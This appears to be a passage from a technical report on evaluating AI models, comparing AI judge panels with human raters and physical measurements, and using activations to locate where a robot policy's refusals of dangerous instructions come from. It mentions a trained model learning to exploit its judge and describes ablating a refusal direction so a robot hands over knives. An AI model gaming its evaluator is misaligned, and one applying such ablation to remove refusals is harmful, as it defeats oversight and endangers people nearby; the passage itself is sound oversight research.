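Larger panels help surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Hossain's team got more independent evidence by adding weaker open models to a panel of leading ones, but the panel's majority verdicts on safety were still right only 71.3% of the time. Detecting an error that all the judges share requires evidence from outside the panel.

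### People, other judges and instruments

The best multimodal judges now come close to individual people on some tasks. In early 2025, the best judges tested in *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) were right 72% of the time, and most did poorly on safety. *PixelBench* (November 2026) had ten people with professional art backgrounds rank pixel art by 12 AI systems. It compared each person's ranking with the average of the other nine, then did the same for GPT-6 Astra. The average rank correlation was 0.578 for people and 0.554 for GPT-6 Astra, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

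GPT-6 Astra was also one of the 12 competitors and ranked itself first. People ranked it first too, which confirms that placement. But not every strong model matches human judgments this well. Claude Opus 5 agreed with the group better than only one of the ten people did, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse than all ten.

Judges are much better at ranking systems than at judging single outputs. In *VibeVideoBench*, the judges' average scores for nine systems had a 0.98 correlation with people's rankings. On individual pairs of videos, the judges agreed with people 73% of the time, and only 63% when the two scores were close. They also gave pairs that people called "both bad" the same average score as other pairs. Their scores could therefore be used to compare systems, but not to decide whether a particular video was acceptable, which a safety check requires.

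Judges' agreement with people also varies by criterion. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) reports about 85% agreement on yes-or-no questions about whether an image followed its instructions. In *MSBench* (2026), judges of single videos agreed with people least on physical plausibility.

A judge from another model family is good enough for comparing many versions of a student on a concrete question, provided people have measured its error rates on similar outputs. Amjith and colleagues used a judge from the same family, a Qwen model that looked for cats in pictures from a Qwen-based generator. This was reasonable because it is easy to check whether a picture contains a cat, and because the same judge also scored the original generator.

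Human panels are necessary when the criterion is a moral or aesthetic question, when a judge is used in a new modality, and when heavy training may have taught the student to exploit the judge. The panel should include people the outputs might affect, since Ren and colleagues' results on speech suggest that average ratings can hide differences between groups. It should also be large enough to show how often people agree, because a judge can't be expected to match human consensus on questions where people disagree.

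Physical measurements are preferable to either whenever they are enough to answer the question. A force sensor can record how hard a robot arm pressed against someone, and a simulator can record whether a knife came within a child's reach. Amjith and colleagues tested for a colour by counting the pixels within 20 degrees of its hue, so they needed no judge. But someone still has to decide which measurements count as harm, because a surgical robot and a clumsy kitchen robot may exert the same force on a person.

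### Reading the student's weights and activations

Behavioural tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Reading the weights can reveal a trait that nobody tested for, as the weight lens did for favourite colours that never appeared in the generated pictures. But it can't show that the trait affects behaviour, so finding an internal change is a reason to run more behavioural tests.

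Activations can show where a loss occurred more precisely than the four comparisons can. If a robot policy's activations clearly separate dangerous instructions from safe ones, but the robot moves the same way for both, then the policy still represents the distinction and the action module doesn't use it. Training on more demonstrations of declining might fix that. If the activations no longer separate the two, fine-tuning may have erased the distinction, and engineers can check by looking for it in the original language model.

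A direction that separates the two groups could also reflect something irrelevant, such as the word "knife". To find out whether the policy uses that direction, researchers have to remove it and see whether the policy stops refusing. They should also remove a random direction of the same size, since disturbing a network in any way can change its behaviour. Both tests should use matched pairs not used to find the original direction. If removing that direction makes the robot hand over knives but doesn't change how it handles toys, and removing the random one doesn't have the same effect, the refusals depended on the original direction.
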